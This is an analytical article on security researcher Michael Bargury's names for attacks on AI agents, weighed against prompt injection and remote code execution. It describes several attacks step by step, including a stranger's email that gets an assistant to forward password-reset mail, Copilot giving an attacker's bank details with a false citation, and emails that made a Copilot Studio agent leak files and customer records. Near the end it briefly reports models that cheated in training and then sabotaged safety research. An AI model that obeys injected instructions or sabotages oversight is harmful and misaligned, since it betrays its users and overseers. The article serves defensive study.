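# Michael Bargury's terms for attacks on AI agents: Remote Copilot Execution, AIjacking and related words

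## Prompt injection, remote code execution and why the name of an attack matters

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, has proposed several names for attacks on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and data so that they can act as well as answer. The two main ones are Remote Copilot Execution, from August 2024, and AIjacking, from April 2025. Both refer to an outsider taking control of someone else's AI assistant, and Bargury proposed both as alternatives to an older term, prompt injection.

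Bargury was a senior security architect at Microsoft before he co-founded Zenity, where he is chief technology officer, as Schwartz (2024) reported in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. He speaks regularly at Black Hat and other large security conferences, according to his Zenity Labs profile page, *Michael Bargury*. Zenity sells security software that finds the AI agents inside a company's systems, works out what each one is for and monitors what it does. SiliconANGLE reported in *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026) that the company had raised $185 million by August 2026. Bargury argues that a good name should convey urgency, and Zenity gains when companies come to see hijacked agents as an urgent problem.

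### How an assistant comes to obey a stranger's email

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to go through the morning's messages and answer the routine ones. The application around the model assembles one text containing, in order, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools (such as searching the mailbox, opening a file or sending a message) and the worker's request. The model continues this text by naming a tool to use, here the one that opens the newest message. Ordinary software opens the message and adds its contents to the end of the text. The model then processes the longer text and picks the next step. If a supplier wants a copy of an invoice, the assistant may search the files, draft a reply, attach the invoice and send it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes agents as a loop of this kind, in which the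 model's output triggers an action and the result returns to the model as input.

Now suppose one message comes from a stranger and contains a note telling the assistant to find the password-reset emails in the mailbox, forward them to the stranger and delete the evidence. Willison (2025) used this example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*. The worker didn't ask for this, but the assistant can already search the mailbox and send mail, so the attack depends mostly on whether the model summarises the note or follows it.

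A language model has no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that system instructions, the user's queries, retrieved documents and the model's own earlier reasoning all arrive as a single stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Developers tag parts of this stream as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. Models are supposed to use text tagged as tool output but never follow any instructions in it.

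Ye and colleagues found the tags to be a weak barrier. They trained classifiers on the models' internal states to measure which source a model assigns a passage to. The models tended to assign text written in a user's style to the user, even when it was inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. So a model may well ignore an injected instruction, but the attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying.

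### The basic terms

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing and tries to override the instructions the developer placed before the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the user is the victim.

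Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. At the time, most people assumed that a model's attacker would be its own user. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. It also foresaw that an email assistant could follow instructions in a message to collect personal data and mail it out. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one planted page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

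A jailbreak is text that makes a model ignore its rules or its developer's instructions, for instance to get a napalm recipe from a chatbot trained to refuse. People use the word loosely. Schwartz, reporting on Bargury's 2024 talks, treated "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreak" as synonyms, while NIST classes jailbreaking as one of several kinds of direct attack. Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection, which puts the attacker's text in front of the model, from jailbreaking, which then overcomes the model's refusal. By this distinction, the stranger's note to the email assistant may not need a jailbreak, because the assistant forwards messages every day.

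Remote code execution (RCE) is a much older idea from ordinary software. It is a flaw that lets an outsider run code of their choice on someone else's system. For example, a web server that mishandles uploaded pictures might run a program that an attacker has disguised as a picture. The attacker could then do anything the server's own software is allowed to do. The harm has no fixed limit, so security staff treat these flaws as emergencies.

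A hijacked email assistant doesn't have to run any code, but it does follow instructions and operate tools. Greshake and colleagues had already written in 2023 that retrieved prompts can act as "arbitrary code". Bargury's term Remote Copilot Execution is based on much the same comparison.

### Willison's coinage and the SQL injection analogy

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on Twitter. He had asked the model to translate text that contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed that instruction. The next day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison named the trick "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He thought the name was obvious because the flaw looked so much like SQL injection. He has since stressed that he named the vulnerability but did not discover it.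 Others may also have coined the term, since a 2025 article in The Economist, which Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, credits him "and others independently" with it.

Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website might ask for a username and paste whatever the visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. An attacker can then type a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database receives the whole command as one string, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote, so it runs the attacker's fragment too. In Willison's example, the fragment deletes the table of users.

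The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately as a value. The database engine never interprets what the visitor typed as a command.

Willison hoped for something similar in language models, a way to call GPT-3 with the instructions in one parameter and the untrusted text in another. Within four days, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) introduced the attack by comparing it to SQL injection, another case of a system treating a user's data as an instruction.

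A reader could also infer from the analogy who should act. Application developers join the strings together, so they are responsible for the bug, but they need a safe alternative, and database software had supplied one. By the same logic, the companies that make language models would supply the separate channel and developers would adopt it. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he still hoped model providers would supply such a channel.

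The same post, written four days after the coinage, was mostly about Willison's doubts. He knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. He quoted another programmer's objection that the old fixes work because SQL injection is an error of syntax, and prompts have no formal syntax to correct. A reader soon pointed out that a GPT-3 editing model already took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, but attackers could still inject instructions through the input. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his original post saying that the parameterised fix now looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

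Even in databases, a fix does nothing until somebody applies it. In a 2024 *Secure by Design Alert*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping products open to SQL injection, although the flaw and its remedies had been widely known for two decades. Attackers had recently used such flaws in a file-transfer application, affecting thousands of organisations.

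### The National Cyber Security Centre's objection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the sharpest criticism of the analogy on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous. He had noticed that many colleagues with web security experience assumed the two problems were alike and could be solved in the same way.

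David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve the application, and the model complies. The model treats data as an instruction, as a database does in SQL injection. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by enforcing a distinction the database engine already makes between instructions, which it carries out, and data, which it stores or looks up. David C argues that a language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and markings around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

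David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if they cannot fix this one, they have to restrict its actions with conventional software. He recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An email assistant would then be unable to search the mailbox or send mail while reading a stranger's message. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

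The analogy still holds, more or less, for the cause of the two flaws. NIST had compared them nine months earlier because language models do not receive data and instructions in separate channels, and David C would be unlikely to dispute that. He argues that engineers know how to build such a channel for a database but not for a language model. The measurements by Ye and colleagues support him, since role tags are an attempt to build that channel and an attacker can override them through choice of style. "No distinction" is probably a little too strong, because the attacks that caused least confusion often failed. But an attacker can still get a model to ignore the distinction, so it gives much weaker protection than a parameterised query.

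The analogy to SQL injection may also make the harm look too small. Brodt and colleagues object that SQL injection mostly damages the database, whereas prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access. The difference is one of degree, because SQL injection sometimes also lets an attacker run code on the database server, as David C notes.

### Bargury's tests for a name

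In *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection*, posted on his blog mbgsec on 28 April 2025, Bargury wrote that an excellent name "hints at ownership, solutions, and urgency to address it". He likened names to equivalence proofs in mathematics. When mathematicians prove that two problems are equivalent, they can apply what they know about one, including any solution, to the other. A name borrowed from an older field can similarly help people who know that field apply their knowledge to a new problem.

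His criteria amount to four tests, which apply to Remote Copilot Execution, AIjacking and his later terms as well as to the word he wanted to replace. Can people tell from the name whose job it is to deal with the problem? Does the name point to a remedy? Does it prompt people to act quickly? Does the knowledge it carries over from the older field hold true in the new one?

By Bargury's own account, the term "prompt injection" helped establish who was responsible for the problem and how urgent it was. Many senior security leaders had lived through the early years of SQL injection, so they already saw the problem as serious and as theirs to solve with developers. They also already had programmes for outsiders to report flaws, taint analysis (tracing where untrusted input travels through a program) and a campaign to separate data from instructions. AI researchers took up the idea of trusted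 and contaminated data, which Bargury credits for both the Instruction Hierarchy, which trains models to rank instructions by source, and CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that uses software around the model to keep data separate from instructions.

The name "prompt injection" fails the fourth test, which undermines its good result on the second. People may assume from the name that a solution to SQL injection carries over, but the name doesn't guarantee this as an equivalence proof would. Bargury mocks the expectation that the AI labs will surely solve prompt injection because SQL injection is solved "at least in the technical sense". David C makes the same complaint from the defender's side. Bargury goes further and argues for the term AIjacking because he doesn't think injection is the whole problem.

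Willison's experience suggests a fifth test that Bargury leaves out, which is whether people hearing a name for the first time will guess its meaning correctly. Willison found that people guess what a new term means instead of looking it up. Those who had never heard of SQL injection took "prompt injection" to mean typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is closer to jailbreaking. Willison (2024) was already complaining about this confusion in March of that year. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that developers who think the term refers to embarrassing chatbot answers often decide that it has nothing to do with them. For his next term, Willison chose "lethal trifecta" because nobody could guess its meaning, and he hoped people would have to ask what the three things were. The term refers to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send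 information out.

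## Remote Copilot Execution: prompt injection compared with remote code execution

Before he proposed AIjacking, Bargury tried naming the attack after remote code execution. He introduced the name on 8 August 2024 at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, in a talk about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Teams and other Microsoft office software. His slides, which Black Hat published as *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), list what an attacker needs: a way in, a jailbreak to control the instructions, and a way out or some other way to cause harm. On one slide he says these add up to an RCE, short for "Remote Code Execution". On the next he strikes out "Code", writes "Copilot" and changes the abbreviation to ~RCE.

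### The definition and the just-in-time application

On 14 August Zenity Labs published Bargury's fuller account, *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024). He defines the two terms side by side:

| Condition | RCE | ~RCE |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | An outsider can get data into the application | An outsider can get data into the application |
| Execution | The application treats the data as code | The model treats the data as instructions |
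| Impact | The application's code can do something that matters | The assistant's capabilities can do something that matters |

Bargury argues that the impact of an attack, such as stolen sensitive data or a deleted record, is the same whether the attacker's instructions are in code or in English.

The argument depends on what Bargury calls a "Just-In-Time" application. An assistant has a list of capabilities, and a component called the orchestrator calls whichever ones the model selects, whereas an ordinary program does only what its developers wrote, including their mistakes. Bargury suggests thinking of this as a small application that the AI writes for a single request, runs once and throws away. The user's request is the specification and the capabilities are the building blocks. If a worker asks for a summary of the morning's email, the application might have two steps, one to fetch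 the messages and one to summarise them. If an attacker's email can add a third step, the attacker is in effect writing part of the application. Bargury admits that these applications aren't literally code, but he finds the comparison useful for working out what could go wrong.

He also wrote that ~RCEs are "an application security vulnerability, not an LLM vulnerability", because they come from the way an application combines code, capabilities and prompts. This is right about two of the three conditions, since developers decide what the assistant reads and what it can do. But the second condition is a weakness of the model, and Bargury expected ~RCEs to continue until AI applications have a strong boundary between data and instructions. He advised developers not to display links or images, to ask for the user's consent before sensitive actions, and not to build users' identities into plugins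 (add-ons that let Copilot act in other systems). These measures mostly limit the damage. His claim is therefore more useful for identifying who can act on the problem than for explaining its cause.

### The bank-details demonstration

Bargury's colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat made the best-known demonstration. The attacker sends an employee an email, which the employee doesn't have to open. Part of the email resembles an answer to a question about a supplier's bank details, but with the attacker's account number. The rest contains instructions for Copilot to rely on this email alone and to cite its source in a particular way. When the employee is about to pay the supplier and asks Copilot for the bank details, Copilot's search is likely to find the email. Copilot then gives the attacker's account number and cites a genuine company file.

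An email can cause the false citation by imitating a search result, because search results arrive in the same stream of text as everything else. Bargury told Schwartz that the answer still pointed to valid information the victim had created, with no sign of an injection.

The demonstration easily meets the first condition, because anyone can send an email and the attacker needs no account at the company. It meets the second when Copilot follows the email's instructions instead of its normal search procedure. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because the attacker controls Copilot's answer and citation, but the employee has to believe the answer and make the payment.

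Zenity's two other ~RCE demonstrations also relied on the user for the last step. In one, Copilot looked through the user's files for the answer to a yes-or-no question and chose a web search based on the answer. The link could reveal the answer to the attacker, but only if the user clicked it, as Willison noted in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*. In the other, Copilot directed the user to a phishing site. Bargury said that a plugin could send data out directly, although according to one of his slides, this depended on which plugins the user had chosen.

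The talk also covered attackers who had already broken into an employee's account and used Copilot to search it or to write convincing phishing messages. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) labels three such demonstrations "post-compromise" and lists them separately from the three labelled RCE. Press reports tended to mix the two groups, but only the RCE demonstrations fit Bargury's definition.

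### Microsoft's defences in 2024 and since

Bargury counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, though his slides list eight, and wrote that none of them prevented the attack. Copilot blocked direct file uploads, deflected bad questions, ended some conversations and carried sensitivity labels over from documents to its answers. It could reach the internet only through Bing, and it wouldn't show web addresses or images. Bargury calls the remaining two "Disengage" and "Trust no-one (not even yourself)". Some of these seem designed to stop a misbehaving user, so it isn't very surprising that they didn't stop an attack sent by email.

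Microsoft said in August 2024 that it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems (PromptRiskDB, *Citations*). Philip Misner, who led Microsoft's AI incident response, told Wired that the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the vulnerabilities (Lazzaro, 2024, *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*). Bargury also praised Microsoft's security teams. His main complaint was that customers couldn't properly monitor Copilot without buying another Microsoft product. Zenity sells its own monitoring, so it had a commercial interest in that complaint.

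The defences have changed a good deal since 2024, when Bargury told Schwartz that he knew of no ready-made tool for detecting hidden instructions and that Microsoft Defender couldn't do it. Microsoft (2025) described several layers of defence, including firmer system prompts, detection tools and Spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that Defender for Office 365 would quarantine emails it identified as prompt injection, by default for eligible customers. Companies can also set a rule that stops Copilot from using external email. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) points out that this rule covers messages that have already arrived. The rule would close the route that the bank-details attack used, but it would also make Copilot less useful.

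Researchers have kept finding other weaknesses. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, in which an email caused Copilot to find internal files and leak their contents. Fortune (2025) quoted Aim's co-founder comparing the attack to "zero click" attacks on mobile phones. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace The Red, reported further Copilot flaws in 2026. He wrote in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that indirect prompt injection has no deterministic fix, so defenders should limit what an agent can do. Microsoft now advises developers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. Bargury had similarly predicted in 2024 that ~RCEs would not be "solved".

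### Cases at the edge of the definition

In Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, Microsoft gives an example of a jailbreak in which a customer coaxes a shop's chatbot into writing something offensive. This isn't an ~RCE, because no outsider has put anything into someone else's conversation.

One of Bargury's slides reads "Jailbreak == RCE", on the condition that the AI can act on the user's behalf. This seems to conflict with his own definition, in which a jailbreak is only one of three parts of RCE. A user who jailbreaks their own assistant hasn't met the remote condition, and often hasn't met the impact condition either. The slogan makes sense only if the attacker already has a way to reach the AI. Bargury's slides also use "jailbreak" loosely, to mean any control over the AI's instructions.

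An attacker could plant a sentence that changes an assistant's summary even if the assistant has no tools and can only summarise text. The security company Permiso did something similar with Microsoft Copilot by adding text to an email, which produced a believable fake security alert in the summary. Bargury would probably count this as ~RCE, since his slides list Copilot's output as a way out and he wrote that he could "in all cases" use Copilot to manipulate its user. But the term is more informative for assistants that can act. If altered summaries count, nearly every assistant meets the third condition, because somebody reads its answers. The comparison with RCE is also weaker, because RCE does its damage whether or not anyone believes what's on the screen.

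Willison's lethal trifecta, which he applied to EchoLeak (Willison, 2025), has different conditions. It would not cover the bank-details attack, which doesn't need to send any private data out. Bargury's third condition covers that attack because he counts any serious effect, including a false answer. His definition includes more attacks, but Willison's makes it clearer to a developer what to remove.

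A single attack on a coding agent can be both an ~RCE and an RCE. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger described how a prompt injection could make GitHub's coding assistant change its own settings and then take over the developer's machine. The agent followed instructions in the attacker's text and ran real code, so the attack met both definitions. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a more recent case in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran an attacker's code while checking a third-party library for security problems.

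### Objections to the comparison

Bargury accepted the objection that copilots don't run code, but called full control over their actions "the equivalent of remote code execution in the world of LLM apps". The objection has also become less accurate, because Microsoft 365 Copilot now writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, when a user asks for a chart or uploads a document for processing (Lahav, 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*).

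The attacker also has to guess roughly what the victim will ask. Bargury accepted this too, and the slide on which he declares the attack complete begins with "a guessable user prompt". He replied that the attacker needs only the general topic, and that Microsoft makes guessing easy by suggesting requests, the first of which was to summarise the user's email. This is a good answer for summaries but a weaker one for the bank details, where the attacker has to know which supplier the company pays and hope that someone asks Copilot about it. Bargury thought, though, that such a precisely aimed attack would be harder for security software to detect.

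Another difficulty is that a language model may respond differently to the same text each time. The security company Tenable found that an injection hidden in a file name didn't work on every attempt (*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*). Bargury claimed full control over every decision Copilot made and every character it wrote, but Zenity Labs gave no success rate. He did say that if Microsoft blocked his jailbreak, finding another would take a few minutes on average and a few hours at most, but that doesn't show how often an attack works. An unreliable method can still be useful to attackers who can send plenty of emails, and many conventional exploits also fail some of the time, but "full control" was too strong a claim without numbers.

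Finally, the attacker can do only what the assistant has permission to do. This is similar to RCE, where the attacker also starts with the permissions of the program they have broken into. Copilot's default permissions are broad and let it search the user's email, Teams messages, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. The two attacks differ more in how long they last. An attacker who can run code on a server can often install something that stays there. According to Bargury, a just-in-time application disappears once it has answered the request, so the attacker may have to start again with the next one.

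### Who used the term

News reports of the talk are weak evidence that the term has caught on, since reporters tend to repeat a speaker's words. Even so, the reports differed in how they used it. Schwartz explained the change from "code" to "Copilot" but left out the tilde. Lazzaro, writing for Fortune, described the same attacks without the term.

Others read the abbreviation as remote code execution. BornCity's *BlackHat 2024* (2024), a post on an independent IT blog, carried the headline "Remote code execution attack on M365 Copilot via email". An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024), listed "potential remote code execution" among the harms. Bargury and Zenity had encouraged this reading. Bargury announced the work on Twitter with "We got an RCE on M365 Copilot by sending an email", and the title of his Zenity Labs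 post also omits the tilde. Zenity's *Remote Copilot Execution*, a sales page, uses the new term in its heading and then warns of "remote code execution attacks". Because only a tilde separates the new abbreviation from the established one, newcomers are likely to guess its meaning wrongly.

Researchers who knew the subject mostly kept using the older terms. In his note on the talk, Willison calls the demonstrations "prompt injection attacks" and never mentions ~RCE. Bargury credited Rehberger with the first "AI RCE" he knew of, but Rehberger called his own Copilot attack prompt injection in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. Rehberger had reported that attack to Microsoft in early 2024, months before Bargury's talk.

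MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now includes the bank-details demonstration. Zenity Labs called the case a "Remote Copilot Execution attack" when it announced the addition in March 2025, in *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, but the catalogue's summary uses the term prompt injection.

### Rubrik's Remote Prompt Execution

A very similar phrase, "Remote Prompt Execution", appeared at Black Hat two years later, in August 2026. Ori Lahav of Rubrik Zero Labs, the security company Rubrik's research group, presented it along with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot called ChatMate. A user uploads a document containing hidden instructions, and Copilot runs the attacker's code in its sandbox. The code escapes through flaws in Microsoft's cloud software and opens a connection to the attacker, who can then send Copilot a prompt, read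 the reply and choose the next prompt.

Lahav defines Remote Prompt Execution as this continuing two-way control, which needs nothing more from the victim after the first trigger. But in the bank-details attack, the attacker writes all the instructions in advance and may never see the result. ChatMate therefore fits Bargury's definition, but the bank-details attack doesn't fit Lahav's. The usage isn't entirely consistent, though, because Lahav's conference abstract, *ChatMate* (2026), describes attackers who "execute arbitrary prompts on a victim's session", which is much closer to ~RCE.

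Lahav calls his term "the prompt-world analogue of Remote Code Execution", the same comparison Bargury made in 2024. He names Reprompt, by the security company Varonis, as the closest related work and doesn't mention Bargury or Zenity. He may well have arrived at the analogy independently. If so, that suggests the comparison comes naturally to security researchers and that Bargury's name for it hadn't come into common use.

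ChatMate compares the two kinds of control unusually directly. Lahav had full administrator access to the machine underneath the sandbox, which is RCE in the ordinary sense, and found the result "a little underwhelming". He could steal only the data that passed through the sandbox in that session. Once he could send prompts to Copilot, he could reach the victim's mail, files, calendar and chats. In this case control of the assistant was more useful to an attacker than control of the computer, which supports Bargury's view of how serious ~RCE can be.

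Lahav reported the flaws in February 2026, and Microsoft had fixed both the sandbox and the escape route by mid-April. Those were ordinary software bugs, but there is no equivalent patch for Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in a document. The term "RCE" could therefore lead a security team to wait mistakenly for an update, just as "injection" could lead it to expect a fix like the parameterised query.

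### Why Bargury moved on

In April 2025, Bargury wrote on his blog, mbgsec, that he still thought the parallel with RCE conveyed urgency and the open-ended nature of the harm, but that the word "Copilot" had "lost favour". It had always tied the name to one company's vocabulary, and the industry was moving on to "agents". That August, Bargury's team looked back at the 2024 talk in its newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, and wrote that things had become worse because agents could act. That ability also made the comparison with RCE more accurate.

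His deeper objection was that the term RCE implies something bad happening to a "well-behaved AI". A web server works properly until an attacker finds a bug, and works properly again once the bug is fixed. Bargury no longer believed that an AI model had a sound state to return to, since it might follow its user's goals, an attacker's or its own. In 2024 he had blamed the way developers built the application, but by April 2025 he was writing that the problem wasn't a bad implementation of a particular agent and that "the entire premise is flawed".

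## AIjacking: naming the outcome instead of the method

In his post "AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection" of 28 April 2025, Bargury disputed the premise that an AI follows its instructions until somebody interferes with it. At the end he suggested the term AI hijacking, or AIjacking, for an attacker turning someone's AI to the attacker's goals. He wrote on mbgsec that he had considered stopping without a new term, because one might dilute his argument.

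### The argument, premise by premise

Bargury starts with the expectation, carried over from SQL injection, that the AI labs will eventually find a fix. Some people do expect this, but others use the term "prompt injection" without expecting it. Willison doubted almost from the start that a fix would be found, and Zenity's own researchers have used the term while explaining why filters will never catch every version. Bargury's argument is a good reason not to rely on the analogy with SQL injection, but a weaker reason to reject the term.

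He also thinks the term makes people imagine malicious content tainting a well-behaved AI. His reply is that the AI was trained on the whole internet, including its worst parts, and is "tainted to its core". This mixes up two problems. Ugly training material may explain why a model can write a convincing extortion letter, but an email assistant follows a stranger's instructions because instructions and data arrive in one stream. A model trained only on harmless text would presumably have the same weakness.

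Bargury's central premise is that "AI inherently does not follow instructions". He says it follows the user's goals, an attacker's goals or its own "all the same". The wording is odd, since an injected note works because the model does follow instructions, including a stranger's. He seems to mean that nothing reliably makes the model serve its user.

Even so, "all the same" goes too far. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, which supports Bargury's remark that all models are susceptible. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Those differences would be hard to explain if every model served an attacker's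 goals as readily as its user's.

Bargury's best premise is that attackers can use different methods. They can inject a prompt directly, manipulate the AI's environment or, "very indirectly", plant traps in its training data. A security team that looks only for malicious prompts could miss a trap that was already in the model when the company bought it. Bargury therefore wants the name to refer to the outcome, which is that an attacker can use the AI's access and tools. This puts the emphasis on agents, since a hijacker can do much less with a chatbot that has no tools.

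Bargury gave up Remote Copilot Execution (~RCE) partly because it implied something bad happening to a well-behaved AI. "AIjacking" has a similar implication, since a hijacked aircraft was flying normally until the hijacker took over. If AI has no sound state to return to, the new name is misleading in the same way.

### What the name suggests doing

"Hijacking" meets Bargury's own criterion of urgency well, but it is less helpful about solutions because the methods it covers need different ones. The company that runs an agent can stop strangers from emailing it, but finding a trap in training data is mostly a job for the company that trained the model.

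In Bargury's defence, "injection" suggests a solution that doesn't exist, and the vague hint in "AIjacking" may be better than a wrong one. Thinking about the outcome could also lead a company to ask what a hijacker could do, and then to remove some of the agent's access and tools, much as David C recommends. But somebody has to explain this, since a newcomer could just as easily conclude that the answer is to keep hijackers out.

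### Where Bargury placed the fault in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Bargury blamed the way developers built their applications. In April 2025 he ruled out a badly built agent, an unusually susceptible model and faulty system instructions as causes. The difference matters to developers because they can repair a fault in their application but can only limit the damage from one in the AI.

The change was smaller than this suggests. Even in 2024 Bargury hadn't expected a complete fix, and most of his advice was about limiting damage. He didn't abandon the old vocabulary either. In August 2025 he called "Assume Prompt Injection" a "great takeaway" in a comment on SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025).

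Bargury made a stronger claim on 25 November 2025, in a note on mbgsec about a paper by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's researchers had trained a model on roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity, and left it to work out the details. Bargury wrote that if an AI derives its conduct from such a broad goal, separating instructions from data is "pointless". An attacker can change the facts the AI reasons from without changing its instructions.

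He is right that separation wouldn't be enough, but "pointless" is too strong. Separation would still block a stranger's plain order to forward the password-reset emails. The attacker would have to invent a situation in which forwarding them seemed sensible, which is harder and gives the agent something to check. The problem doesn't depend on broad goals either, since a false account number can mislead an assistant whose only task is to look up a supplier's bank details.

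### Three illustrations

These invented cases show how far the term reaches.

Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to buy paper from the supplier with the best reviews, and the agent orders from a dishonest supplier that has posted hundreds of fake reviews. Nobody has given the agent a false instruction, so this isn't prompt injection. It might be AIjacking, because the attacker has benefited from the agent's ability to spend money. But Bargury describes the attacker as hijacking the agent's goal, and this agent is still pursuing the goal its owner set. Human buyers fall for fake reviews too, and most people would call this fraud. Counting it as AIjacking would extend the term to nearly any lie that an agent acts on.

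Storing false information in an assistant's memory is closer to hijacking. Microsoft warns that someone who can plant "spurious facts" there gains lasting influence over what the assistant does for its user.

Suppose an attacker fills public websites with sample code. A model trained on those pages learns to install a certain package whenever a project contains a certain phrase. A year later, a company's coding agent finds the phrase in an ordinary project and installs the package, which the attacker controls. "AIjacking" describes this better than "prompt injection", because the attacker never sent the agent anything. If the sample code had only made the model a worse programmer, the attacker would have sabotaged it without gaining control.

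AIjacking requires an attacker, so the term doesn't cover an agent that deletes the only backups because it has to free up disk space, however bad the result. Bargury plainly takes harm without an attacker seriously, though. His argument also covered an AI following "its own internal goals", and on the day of his note about broad goals, he posted another about models that learned to cheat in training and then went on to sabotage safety research and cooperate with hackers.

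### The Copilot Studio case

Zenity Labs put the new word "AIjacking" in the title of a July 2025 article about a customer service agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making agents, and Microsoft had featured it on its YouTube channel. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *A Copilot Studio Story*, the agent watches an inbox, looks up the history of each customer who writes in, chooses a suitable consultant and emails them the details.

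Zenity built a simplified replica, connected it to the customer database Salesforce and attacked it by email. The attack didn't require any employee to open, click on or approve anything. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* reproduces the MITRE ATLAS record of it. The researchers first sent messages telling any agent that read them to reply to an address they chose. After a reply confirmed that an agent was there, they sent further messages that got it to name its data files and tools. They then asked for the contents of one file, and the agent emailed them all of it. With another message, they got it to fetch customer records from Salesforce and send those too.

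The replica's file had only about ten rows, and the Salesforce reply contained dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the current version of the article, estimates that an agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Emptying a large company's database would therefore take many emails, and someone might notice.

Zenity reported the vulnerability to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April. On 28 April, the day Bargury posted his argument for the new term, Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and awarded Zenity $8,000. Zenity's tests suggested the fix was mainly a filter for malicious prompts. The original messages stopped working, but Zenity Labs warned that attackers could find others by changing the wording, tone or language.

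The attack fits Bargury's definition of AIjacking. It also meets the impact condition of ~RCE more easily than the bank-details attack did, because nobody had to believe a false answer. But the older term, indirect prompt injection, describes it just as well, since that was the method throughout.

The case also doesn't fit well with two of Bargury's claims. He had written that an attacker only needs to hijack the agent's goal, and the agent will work out how to do the harm. But here the researchers had to find the names of the file and the tool, and tell the agent how to use them. More capable agents may well need less help. He had also written that bad implementation wasn't the problem, but Zenity criticised McKinsey for letting any email trigger the agent. A list of approved senders would probably have kept this attacker out.

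The article uses "AIjacking" only in its title and "prompt injection" throughout the body. It first appeared as *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), and Zenity Labs later added the campaign name AgentFlayer to the front of the title.

### Earlier and rival "hijacking" terms

The security company Legit Security used the word before Bargury did. In October 2023 it gave the name "AIJacking", with a capital J, to an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When an account changes its name, the site redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops working, and any program that still uses the old name downloads the stranger's model instead. Legit Security found tens of vulnerable accounts. It took over the old name of one account whose models had been downloaded more than 250,000 times in total.

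Legit Security adapted its term from "RepoJacking", the same attack on shared code. Legit Security's attacker replaces the model, while Bargury's takes control of an AI that is already in use. But if the replacement model contained a trap and a company's agent ran on it, Bargury would probably also call the result AIjacking, since his definition allows any method.

"LLMjacking" is easy to confuse with both. It means stealing paid access to language models, usually with someone else's credentials, so the victim gets the bill. NHIMG, which publishes a journal on machine identities and credentials, distinguishes this theft from hijacking an agent while it runs.

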